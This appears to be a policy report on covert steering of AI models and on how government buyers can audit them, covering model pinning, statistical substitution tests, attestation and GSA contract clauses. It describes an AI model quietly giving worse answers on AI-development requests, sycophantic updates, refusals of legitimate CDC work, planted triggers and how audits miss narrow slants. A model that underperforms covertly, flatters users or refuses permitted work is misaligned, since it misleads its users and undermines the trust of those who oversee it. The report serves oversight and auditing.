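In its briefs, the government several times cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. Lin's order includes no examples of the refused prompts, but a disease agency's questions about dangerous pathogens could easily resemble those of someone trying to make a weapon. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful requests in real time and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has nothing that can do this.

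When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The record contains no sign that the company restricted the agency maliciously or carelessly, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. The incident is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was hostile to the government.

The case is better evidence of what a developer can do while a model is in use. Anthropic's general customer rules limited what the CDC could do with Claude, and the agency needed the company's help to get past them. CDC staff could at least see the refusals and complain. If Claude had instead given them slightly worse answers, as Claude Fable 5 did with some requests about AI development in June 2026, they might never have noticed.

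A House aide who uses ChatGPT is in much the same position as the CDC, because the model runs on a service that the developer can change at any time. The court's findings about static models don't apply to that use, and they may not apply to every civilian agency either. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, but the court evidence about sealed models concerned the Pentagon's systems.

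### Power before delivery, at an update and during use

The table sets out what the court record implies about each stage, together with some inferences from how these systems work.

| Stage | What the developer can do | What could prevent or expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Choose the training data, reward some answers over others, plant a trigger | The customer's tests; the developer's training records, if the customer can get them |
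| At an update | All of the same things, in the replacement model | The same checks; the customer can also compare the new model with the old one, or refuse it |
| During use, sealed | Nothing to the model, and it cannot see the prompts | The developer has no connection to the model |
| During use, commercial service | Refuse or filter requests; change the system prompt, the routing or the model itself | Visible refusals; earlier answers that somebody saved |

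A developer can limit a model's abilities quite precisely before delivery. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who denied that the company degrades answers about AI research "at serving time", but said it had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's research skills in training. Fable 5.2 is a commercial model, and the company has acknowledged the limit. But if a government received a sealed copy of such a model, the copy would have the same limit, and isolating it would not remove the limit.

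Sealing a model also gives power to whoever runs the platform, which at the Pentagon could be the department itself, a cloud provider or a contractor. Of the seven layers at which a company can change an answer, Anthropic keeps only those that shape the weights before delivery. The platform's operator controls the system prompt, the choice of sources, the routing and the filters. A contractor could add slanted instructions to an unbiased model, and could also see the prompts, which Anthropic cannot. The lawsuits examined Anthropic's conduct, so they provide very little evidence about what these other companies could do.

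Fixing a deployment to one version keeps out a poisoned update only for as long as the customer declines to update. Developers release stronger models every few months, and few military users will want to stay far behind. Each replacement raises the question again of what the developer did in training. The department's one advantage at that point is that it can compare the old and new models on the same prompts before it lets anyone rely on the new one.

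### Open limits and hidden changes

Much of the dispute came from treating a contract term as if it were tampering. Michael wrote that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin replied that Congress had aimed the law at "covert acts or hacks", and that openly insisting on contract terms was neither.

The difference matters just as much for steering, because a clause prohibiting mass surveillance doesn't change any answer that Claude gives. The department knew about both limits, could bargain over them and could buy from another vendor. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. A customer that doesn't know a model has been changed can't bargain over the change or switch vendors because of it. If Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to guide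 autonomous weapons and told the department, that would have been steering in the sense used so far, but not covert steering.

Some of the government's supporters object more to the open limits than to hidden tampering. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. A military can reasonably want suppliers that won't dispute its orders, but it can choose such suppliers without showing that anyone might sabotage a model.

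The government argued that a company with convictions strong enough to insist openly on limits might do in secret what it had failed to get by contract. Strong convictions are a motive, but a public refusal is weak evidence of a secret plan. A company that meant to slant its model covertly would do better to sign the contract, keep quiet and retain the department's trust. Developers that accept "all lawful uses" control their own training as fully as Anthropic does, so excluding one outspoken supplier leaves the technical risk unchanged. The designation may even have made matters worse by discouraging suppliers from voicing objections. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

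The older statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and to explain to Congress why they would not work. Lin found no sign that he had. Such measures might have included keeping an already approved version of Claude in service, testing replacements for longer or asking to inspect Anthropic's training records. The department never said why they would fall short, so the California case did not settle how well they would protect a customer against a poisoned model.

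## What does fixing the model version guarantee, and can a customer check it?

Fixing the model version guarantees, at best, that the weights stay the same. The software around them can still change the answers, and any slant already in the weights remains. Most customers also have to trust the vendor about which version is running. Statistical tests can check this, but they need a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison, and for a closed model usually only the developer has one.

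Model pinning means keeping a deployment on one identified version until the customer agrees to change it. A House aide who uses ChatGPT in a browser can't really do this, because OpenAI can update a model without changing its name in the menu. An agency that builds its own software on an API has more choice over which version it uses.

### Four grades of pinning

An alias, a name that the vendor can move from one model to another, gives the weakest guarantee. Google offers aliases ending in "latest", points them to each new release and gives customers two weeks' notice by email. On May 19, 2026, it moved gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to a copy of its changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026). An agency whose software used that name got a different model without changing its code. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes similar aliases that always point to the newest stable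 model. A vendor can also change the model behind a name that sounds specific. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API and kept the name.

The next grade is a fixed version on the vendor's servers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes "snapshots", which let customers lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent. But OpenAI's list of snapshots and aliases for that model contains only one name, gpt-6-astra, and customers can't tell from the name whether it is a snapshot or an alias.

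Anthropic is more explicit, promising in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights or configuration behind a model ID and that a new version gets a new ID. The names are confusing, though, because claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a fixed version.

The promise does not cover the serving software. Anthropic lists three parts that can change while the model ID stays the same: the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's list of likely ones. It tells customers that an update to this software is the most likely cause of any unexpected differences they notice. That is probably right, but it doesn't help a customer tell a harmless update from a slant that someone introduced in the same software.

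A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as happened with Claude Fable 5. At launch, the model had hidden limits on help with AI development. Within days, Anthropic removed them and began openly switching such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, WinBuzzer (2026) reports. Anthropic later adjusted the biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests, according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. The model was still called claude-fable-5, so a customer who had pinned it on launch day would have seen its behaviour change at least twice.

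A customer who pins one model may still get answers from another. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that lets a second model answer when a classifier blocks a request. If the customer accepts the default, Anthropic chooses the second model, and later messages in the conversation may go straight to it for about an hour. An agency can instead name up to three fallback models that it has tested, or turn the option off and accept the refusal. Each response includes the name of the model that answered. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), saves that name with each answer, but the name is supplied by the vendor.

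A customer gets a stronger guarantee by keeping the weights in its own environment, where the developer can't access them, as the Pentagon does with Claude. The platform's operator can then check that the files haven't changed by comparing their cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum, with the one from the day of delivery.

Open weights with a known hash give the strongest guarantee. Anyone who downloads the same file gets the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. An agency can therefore confirm for itself that its copy is identical to the one researchers elsewhere have tested. With sealed closed weights, only the agency and its contractors can study the file.

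| Grade | What stays fixed | What can still change | How a customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | The name | The weights and everything around them | Compare new answers with saved ones |
| Fixed version on the vendor's servers | The weights, if the vendor keeps its promise | Routing, filters, sampling and search; the system prompt in the vendor's own apps | Statistical tests; signed reports from secure hardware, where the vendor offers them |
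| Closed weights in the customer's environment | The weights | Prompts, search, routing and filters, all under the platform operator's control | Compute the hash and compare it with the one at delivery |
| Open weights with a known hash | The weights | The same parts, under the control of whoever runs the model | Compute the hash and compare it with anyone else's |

Search is the hardest part to keep fixed at any grade. Even if the agency runs everything itself, web documents change from day to day, so it can fix them only by supplying its own collection.

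### A slant that was there on the first day

Pinning preserves any slant that the developer trained into the weights before delivery, as it would in the Pentagon's sealed copies. Suppose an agency uses a pinned model to summarise comments on a rule about reporting AI incidents, and the model is slightly biased against rules for AI companies. The summaries will reflect that bias even if the hash matches and every test confirms that the agency is running the version it chose.

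Pinning does let staff investigate a commenter's complaint about the summaries by running the same comments through the same weights again and looking for a pattern. With an alias, the model that wrote the summaries may already be gone. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models long-term, so an investigator could in principle test an old version years later if the company gave them access.

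### What a pinned customer misses

An agency that refuses updates keeps the old model's faults. If researchers find a prompt that gets round the model's safety training, the developer may fix this only in the next version. The agency also misses improvements in quality. Finke and Casper found that at each of the four companies whose models favoured their maker, the newest model was the least biased, so an agency that stayed on an older one might keep a stronger bias.

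Some fixes arrive without a new model version. Anthropic's change to the biology classifier reached customers who had pinned Fable 5, because the classifier is separate from the model. An agency with a sealed copy would have to install such a fix itself. Unwanted changes can reach customers the same way, and a customer that blocks them also loses the useful fixes unless it reviews each change.

Updates can also make a model worse. A customer on an older fixed version would have avoided OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. A sensible compromise is probably to stay on a tested version, run the replacement beside it on the agency's own questions, and switch once staff have read the differences in the answers. The vendor decides how much time the agency has to do this.

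### Retirement dates

Vendors withdraw old versions to make room for new ones. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent list, and each model's age runs from the date in its version name.

| Version | Stops answering | Notice | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
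| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | January 14, 2027 | 3 months | 26 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 22, 2027 | 60 days | 15 months |
| GPT-5.1 | April 1, 2027 | 6 months | 17 months |

A federal rule can easily take longer than that from first draft to final text. An agency that pinned Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the start would have had to change models partway through, so the comments it processed before and after the switch would not be strictly comparable.

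Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it shuts down a public model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI's list of shutdowns shows three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with no reason given. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep a model after its shutdown date. Amazon sets its own dates for models on its Bedrock platform, and Google does the same for Claude on its service, so an agency that buys through either company needs to check that company's dates.

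Customers can't always avoid a model's retirement by switching to its undated name. In *Clarification needed*, a question on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had pinned a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether switching to the undated name would be safe, and whether OpenAI recommended another replacement in the same price range. OpenAI's list gives the same shutdown date for the dated version and the undated name.

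Anthropic's sixty days are enough to run a few thousand test questions, but they seem short for a public body that also has to read the answers, consult lawyers and approve a new system.

### The auditor's null hypothesis

Until a model version is retired, a customer may want evidence that it is getting the version it pays for. A vendor might serve a different model, by mistake or to save money. It might also serve a quantized copy of the right model, which stores the weights in fewer digits. Quantization makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.

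Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set the problem out as a statistical test. Language models answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor compares how often each answer occurs. The null hypothesis is that the service is honest:

P_actual(y | x) = P_specified(y | x), for all prompts x in the test's range

Here P(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a reference copy of the specified model, then calculates how unlikely the difference between them would be if the hypothesis were true. A large enough difference is evidence against the hypothesis, but a small one doesn't prove the models are identical, because the auditor may have used too few prompts or the wrong ones.

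Simpler checks often fail. When Cai and colleagues asked several open models what they were, the models could usually name their family but not their size or whether they were compressed versions. No commercial service exactly matched the output of the researchers' own copy across 100 prompts, even with the software set to always choose the most likely word, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Compression also barely changed scores on standard tests. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

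### Comparing two sets of answers

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of answers are. It compares the similarity of answers within each set with their similarity across the sets:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference model, y and y′ are answers from the service, E is the average over pairs, and k is a score of how alike two answers are. Cai and colleagues define k as the number of positions where two answers have the same token. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the sets as within them, so MMD² should be close to zero.

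Suppose an agency asks the reference model and the service 100 times each whether a reporting deadline is reasonable, with "yes" or "no" as the only allowed answers. The reference model answers "yes" 70 times and the service 50 times. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability is 0.50 for two answers from the service, and also for one answer from each. MMD² is then 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

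The auditor can judge whether 0.08 is large by shuffling all 200 answers, splitting them into two new groups of 100 and recalculating the figure, perhaps 1,000 times. Only about six shuffles in 1,000 would give 0.08 or more, so chance is a poor explanation. With the same percentages but only 20 answers from each source, about a third of the shuffles would give 0.08 or more, so the auditor could conclude very little.

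In the tests by Cai and colleagues, this method seldom detected compression in the smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but performed no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version.

### The rank-based test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each request. For each of 100 prompts, they take one answer from the service and 100 from a reference copy on their own machine, for a total of 100 paid requests and 10,000 local ones.

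The reference model scores every answer by how unexpected its words are. At each step it ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score averages the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens that the answer actually used. A high score means that the reference model would have found the wording unusual. The researchers then compute where the service's answer falls among the m = 100 reference answers to the same prompt:

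r = (number of reference scores below it + U × number of ties) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's score exceeds 70 of the 100 reference scores and ties with none, r is 0.70. When the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so over many prompts the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are, with the n values sorted from smallest to largest:

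ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and ω² would be 1/48, or about 0.02. If the ranks are instead 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the service's wording is consistently unusual. The squared gaps between these ranks and the even ones add up to about 0.59, and adding 1/48 gives an ω² of about 0.61. The usual threshold for a significant result is about 0.46, so the auditor would reject the hypothesis that the models are the same. A real audit needs far more than four prompts.

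Zhu and colleagues scored the test by its average chance of detecting a change, across cases ranging from no altered answers to all of them. It easily detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, scoring 0.86 to 0.90 out of 1. With prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, it scored 0.39 to 0.64 for heavy compression (4 bits per weight) and at most 0.13 for light compression (8 bits). With maths and coding prompts, it scored as low as 0.14 for heavy compression and at most 0.25 for light compression. The test also detected retraining on as few as 500 examples, but that retraining changed the model's general behaviour, whereas a slant on one bill would leave most answers unchanged.

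The test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in at least 96% of trials at two commercial providers. For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, the rank-based test rarely flagged the model, but the MMD test flagged it every time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, MMD flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

### Honest vendors that fail the test

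Tests for whether a vendor has switched models can give a false alarm when the vendor has only added a system prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with unchanged weights, adding one of three system messages each time: a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Across the 15 combinations of model and message, the MMD test wrongly reported a different model in 10 and the rank-based test in 8. The blank space alone caused this error in the MMD test for three of the five models.

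Such additions seem to be common. Wang and colleagues checked 75 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models. They compared the number of input tokens each service reported with the number they had sent, and the two differed at 44% of the services. Nine services each added a fixed number of extra tokens to every request, from 1 to 25. Convovo used a similar clue to notice the unexplained tokens in its requests to Grok.

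To avoid these false alarms, Wang and colleagues ignore the wording of the answers and look at which tools a model chooses. One prompt asks the model to schedule a team meeting for Thursday at 2 p.m. and offers four calendar tools with different names and identical descriptions. A model's choices among such tools follow a stable pattern. Their method, AgentProv, runs 20 such tasks 50 times each and uses an MMD test to compare the choices. An audit therefore takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar at typical prices.

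| Result | MMD on text | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of different models told apart | 630 of 630 | 630 of 630 | 630 of 630 |
| Models wrongly judged different from themselves | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| False alarms with the three system messages | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| False alarms with a safety policy as system prompt | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| False alarms with instructions for an AI agent | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
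| Commercial services flagged | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Nobody outside the nine commercial services knows what they were running, so the last row can't show which test was right. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier audits that relied on text. One flagged 11 of 31 services offering Llama. In the other, 46% of 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 that was running a small Chinese model, GLM-4-9B. Some of the services that failed may have been running the model they advertised, because a system prompt can easily set off text-based tests.

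AgentProv's insensitivity to hidden system prompts is useful to someone who only wants to check that the weights are right, but it is a weakness for an agency worried about covert instructions, which may need to find such a prompt. Running both kinds of test would help. If the tool choices match and the wording doesn't, the change is more likely to be in a prompt or some other layer around the model than in the choice of model. Someone still has to read the prompt to learn whether it contains a greeting or a political instruction.

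### Whose copy to trust

The rank-based test needs a reference model on the auditor's own machine, so it works only for models whose weights the auditor has. AgentProv can also use a developer's official API as the reference. Nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter all matched the same models from OpenAI's own service. An agency that buys ChatGPT or Claude through a reseller could check the reseller this way by buying a little access directly from the developer.

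The method can't check whether the developer itself has slanted the model. If OpenAI served a slanted model both directly and through resellers, the answers from both would match, and there is no outside copy of GPT-6 Astra to compare them with.

A customer can, however, compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, as Cen and colleagues did during the 2024 election. An agency that saves 1,000 answers on the day it pins a model can send the same prompts each month and use the MMD test to compare the new answers with the saved ones, without access to the model's weights.

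Vendors also control how much a tester can see. The probabilities a model assigns to its words give a stronger signal than the words alone, and Cai and colleagues consider them the best evidence available without special hardware. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic's returned none. The tests also assume that both sides use the same randomness settings. Anthropic removed those settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, so testers who use that version can't set randomness to zero the way Cen and colleagues did and must rely on the default not changing.

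### What a statistical test can miss

A test covers only the prompts in it. If one ordinary request in 10,000 concerns the AI Kill Switch Act, a test of 100 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including a prompt about it. A service that changed its answers on that bill alone would almost always pass. An agency is more likely to catch such a change if it writes prompts about the decisions it faces, though it has to guess which subjects matter.

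Repeated tests also produce false alarms. An agency that tested an unchanged model every week at the customary 5% significance level would expect two or three a year. It could require stronger evidence before acting, but would then miss more small changes. It needs a plan for responding to alarms, such as repeating the test with new prompts and asking the vendor what it changed.

A real difference isn't proof of misconduct either, because different chips, a new version of the serving software or a stray space can all produce one. Wang and colleagues therefore advise auditors to check a result against the vendor's documents and other clues, such as token counts. Cai and colleagues conclude that no test based on software alone can reliably catch a vendor determined to hide a substitution.

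### Signed reports from secure hardware

Attestation gives the customer a report, signed by the processor, that identifies the software the machine has loaded, so the customer doesn't have to guess the model from its answers. Cai and colleagues built a working example in which each component checks the next.

The processor starts an isolated virtual machine whose memory the vendor's other software can't read or alter. During startup, the hardware records hashes of the operating system's core files. One of those files contains a program that checks the disk that stores the software that runs the model. That software checks the hash of the weights before loading them. An Nvidia graphics chip with matching security features, connected through a protected channel, does the heavy computation. The processor then signs the recorded hashes with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer.

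The customer checks the signature and compares the recorded hashes with the expected ones. The isolated machine also creates its own encryption key, so the customer can tell that the answers come from that machine and that nothing in between has altered them.

The customer has to trust the companies that made the chips, such as Intel or AMD for the processor and Nvidia for the graphics chip. Somebody also has to inspect the software that runs the model, since nobody can tell from a hash what a secret program does. The weights of a closed model can stay secret. The customer can't examine them, but can then confirm that the model's name always refers to the same hash. That would let a customer check Anthropic's promise about model IDs.

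Attestation covers only what is inside the isolated machine. A vendor could put the system prompt and filters there and publish their text or hashes. If it runs them on another server, the attestation report does not cover them.

The security features seem to slow the model only modestly. On a model with 8 billion parameters running on a single graphics chip, they cut total output by about 3% when 64 requests ran at once and by 15% when only one did. The first word arrived 6 to 11 milliseconds later. Cai and colleagues did not test a frontier model spread over many chips, where the slowdown could differ.

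The larger obstacle is whether vendors are willing to offer attestation. Apple introduced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for its own models in 2024. Microsoft and Google have rented out secure machines with Nvidia chips on which customers can run open weights, so an agency could have attestation for a model such as Llama if it set up the software itself. Anthropic promises stable versions in its guide to model IDs, as does OpenAI in its description of snapshots, but neither document offers a signed report that would let a customer confirm that the weights behind a name are the same as last month's.

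## What do published prompts and change notices reveal?

Published prompts and change notices reveal what a company chooses to disclose about its model, which can be substantial. In July 2025, outsiders could connect Grok's turn to the right with particular instructions because xAI had published them. But the company writes both the prompts and the notices, and a customer usually can't confirm that they are complete or that they match the product in use.

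### What xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In May 2025, after an unauthorised edit made Grok talk about South Africa, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its review of changes and monitor Grok around the clock. It soon began publishing the prompts on GitHub, both for the Grok chatbot and for the bot that replies to posts on X. GitHub records the date and wording of every edit, and The New York Times used earlier versions of the prompts to test Grok's politics.

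The other two promises, review and monitoring, did not prevent Grok's antisemitic posts that July. xAI did keep its promise to publish prompts for its consumer products, at least through the summer of 2025. But in October 2026, Convovo's researchers found unexplained text in their requests to Grok's API, so a contractor who builds a government tool on the API can't count on seeing everything the model receives.

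Anthropic has published dated system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, but it says they don't apply to its API. An agency that builds its own tool on Claude therefore starts without these prompts and their instruction to treat political viewpoints in equal depth. Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that the published text also left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which help determine the sources Claude consults.

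OpenAI publishes rules for its models instead of ChatGPT's prompts. Its Model Spec, first released in 2024 and revised several times, describes how the company wants its models to behave in ChatGPT and the API. The February 2025 version forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. This comes close to describing the slanted summary that a House aide has to worry about. But a model can fail to follow the Spec. The same version also forbade flattering users, and two months later OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that did so.

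None of the three companies seems to publish the prompts for the versions it sells to governments. In many cases the company couldn't, because the agency or a contractor writes them.

### What a reader of the prompt can miss

Publishing a prompt is most useful for exposing crude instructions. In February 2025, users found the line protecting Musk and Trump by reading Grok's prompt, without testing the model.

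The prompt a vendor publishes may not be the one the model receives. Comparing token counts can reveal extra text, but the vendor could hide an instruction by leaving it out of the count.

The prompt is only one of the seven layers at which a company can change a model's answers. Nothing in Grok 4's prompt, for example, explained why the model searched for Musk's opinions.

Even a complete and accurate published prompt can mislead readers, because a short, sensible-looking line can have a large effect. Suppose a vendor instructs its model to prefer quantified evidence when summarising bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers can estimate what the Act's shutdown controls would cost them, but nobody has a reliable figure for the harm that an emergency shutdown would prevent. The summary could then include a number for every objection but only half a line on the main argument in favour.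 Most people who read the instruction would approve of it. To see its effect, they would have to compare summaries produced with and without it.

### Logs that a vendor can't quietly rewrite

A vendor could make its disclosures more credible by keeping a signed and dated log of every prompt it uses. One method is a hash chain, in which the vendor computes a short code for each new version:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ tₙ ‖ pₙ)

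Here pₙ is the text of the nth prompt, tₙ is the time it went into use, hₙ₋₁ is the code for the previous version, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins items end to end. The vendor signs and publishes each code. If it later alters the record of prompt 12, the code for prompt 12 changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who saved the code for prompt 30 would notice. Web browsers already depend on related public logs to catch fraudulent website security certificates.

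Such a log would have let outsiders check xAI's statement that Grok's prompt had not changed when its answer about misinformation softened in April 2025.

The chain stops a vendor from rewriting past log entries, but it doesn't prove that every customer got the logged prompt. To show that, the vendor could attach a signed receipt to each answer, containing the hash of the full input, which the customer would check against the log. A vendor could still issue a false receipt, but the customer would then hold signed evidence against it. If secure hardware produced the receipt, as in attestation, the customer would have to trust the vendor even less.

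An agency's most useful right is probably to see the full input, including every instruction, retrieved document and stored fact that the software added to the question. Companies have reasons to resist, because a prompt can show people how to get around a safeguard and rivals can copy it. Those objections are weaker for political instructions than for safety rules, and a contract could require the agency to keep the text confidential.

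GSA came close to asking for this in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft counted system prompts created for the government as government data, which the government would own. It also required AI systems to report their routing decisions with reasons, and to provide links and excerpts for the material they retrieved. Staff could have seen which model answered and whose analysis it used, but not what the search left out or what the developer's own prompts contained.

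The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, objected on behalf of resellers that its members can neither guarantee a model's neutrality nor compel developers to disclose intermediate steps (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). This is a fair complaint about who should bear the duty. It also confirms that when an agency buys through a reseller, the reseller may not know what the developer has changed.

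### The order on "woke AI" and memorandum M-26-04

US government customers no longer depend entirely on what companies choose to publish. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) quotes both. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

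That last exception makes the order partly a disclosure rule. Vendors may satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A company could apparently keep a slant if it disclosed it, so the order mainly restricts hidden slants. But the neutrality principle covers only partisan or ideological judgments. A model that favours its maker's position on legal liability serves a commercial interest, so it might violate only the vaguer duty to be objective.

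On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and purchasing for the White House, issued instructions for carrying out the order. ExecutiveGov reports that the memorandum, M-26-04, requires agencies to get enough information from a vendor to judge whether a model complies, while avoiding demands for model weights. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), the minimum includes an acceptable use policy and model, system or data cards.

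Anthropic disclosed Claude Fable 5's silent limits in one paragraph of its 319-page system card, so an agency that asked for the card would have had the facts. But companies write these cards about their own products, and a company that wanted to keep a slant secret would leave it out. Under M-26-04, an agency can therefore collect a full set of documents even though nobody outside the company has tested their claims.

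### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA has written more specific duties into a contract clause numbered 552.239-7001. It issued a draft in March 2026 and a heavily revised one on June 17, on which it took comments until August 3. The June text had the most detailed terms on changes, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, set out:

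- 30 days' written notice before any planned material change affecting services, such as adding, replacing or materially changing a model or a company in the supply chain.
- 30 days' notice before withdrawing or replacing a model, with access to its successor during an evaluation period.
- Notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially increases output bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful.

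Each notice had to describe the change, its drawbacks, how the contractor had evaluated it and how to reverse it. The government could also run unannounced automated tests at any time with its own benchmarks, which it had to reveal only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against the contractor, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

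GSA announced the clause's final text on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA still has not completed the formal rulemaking. It issued the clause as a class deviation, which remains policy until the agency withdraws it or writes it into its regulations after another round of public comment. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to include it in a November 6 update of its Schedule contracts, the standing agreements through which agencies buy commercial products.

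*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final text keeps the seven-day notice and the right to run tests. The article does not mention the 30-day notice.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that a contractor supplies or uses under the contract | Language models that process government data, except those inside common products such as word processors | Government purchases of chatbots, agents and similar tools; normally not a contractor's internal use |
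| Duty on bias | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and neutral, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | A flat duty to ensure neutrality, and a ban on deliberate slanting | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; the ban on slanting is gone |
| Notice of a change that increases bias | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
| Government tests | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, with disclosure if the government acts on the results | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |
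| Contractor's liability for shutdown costs after termination | Reasonable costs | Up to a share set by the contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The removal of the June ban matters most for covert steering. The ban prohibited contractors from introducing partisan or ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved sources, system prompts or other settings, so it covered most of the ways a company can slant an answer. The final duty to use reasonable efforts towards accuracy is easier to meet, and a selective summary made of true sentences might not breach it.

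GSA's final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, some of which the June draft might have missed. Under the draft, a vendor could have argued that Copilot fell under the exclusion for common products because it works inside a word processor.

The final clause probably covers fewer consultancies than the June draft, however. Suppose a firm uses its own ChatGPT subscription to sort 4,000 public comments and gives the agency a summary. Pullin and colleagues read the June draft as potentially covering such a firm, because it uses a model internally to prepare its work. The final clause normally doesn't apply if the government neither receives nor uses the tool itself, even though officials rely on the summary.

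Subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this, arguing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for privacy, but a model's slant comes from its developer. If a developer hands over a sealed copy of its model and never handles an agency's data, the clause may not oblige it to report that its newest version is more biased. The main contractor would still have to use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, but it could report the change only if it knew about it.

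### What a notice is worth

Under the GSA terms, a contractor has seven days to notify an agency, counted from when it identifies the problem, which may be long after the change. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, so a contractor could have met the deadline and still notified an agency after the model was gone. By then, an aide could already have circulated a memo written with the model.

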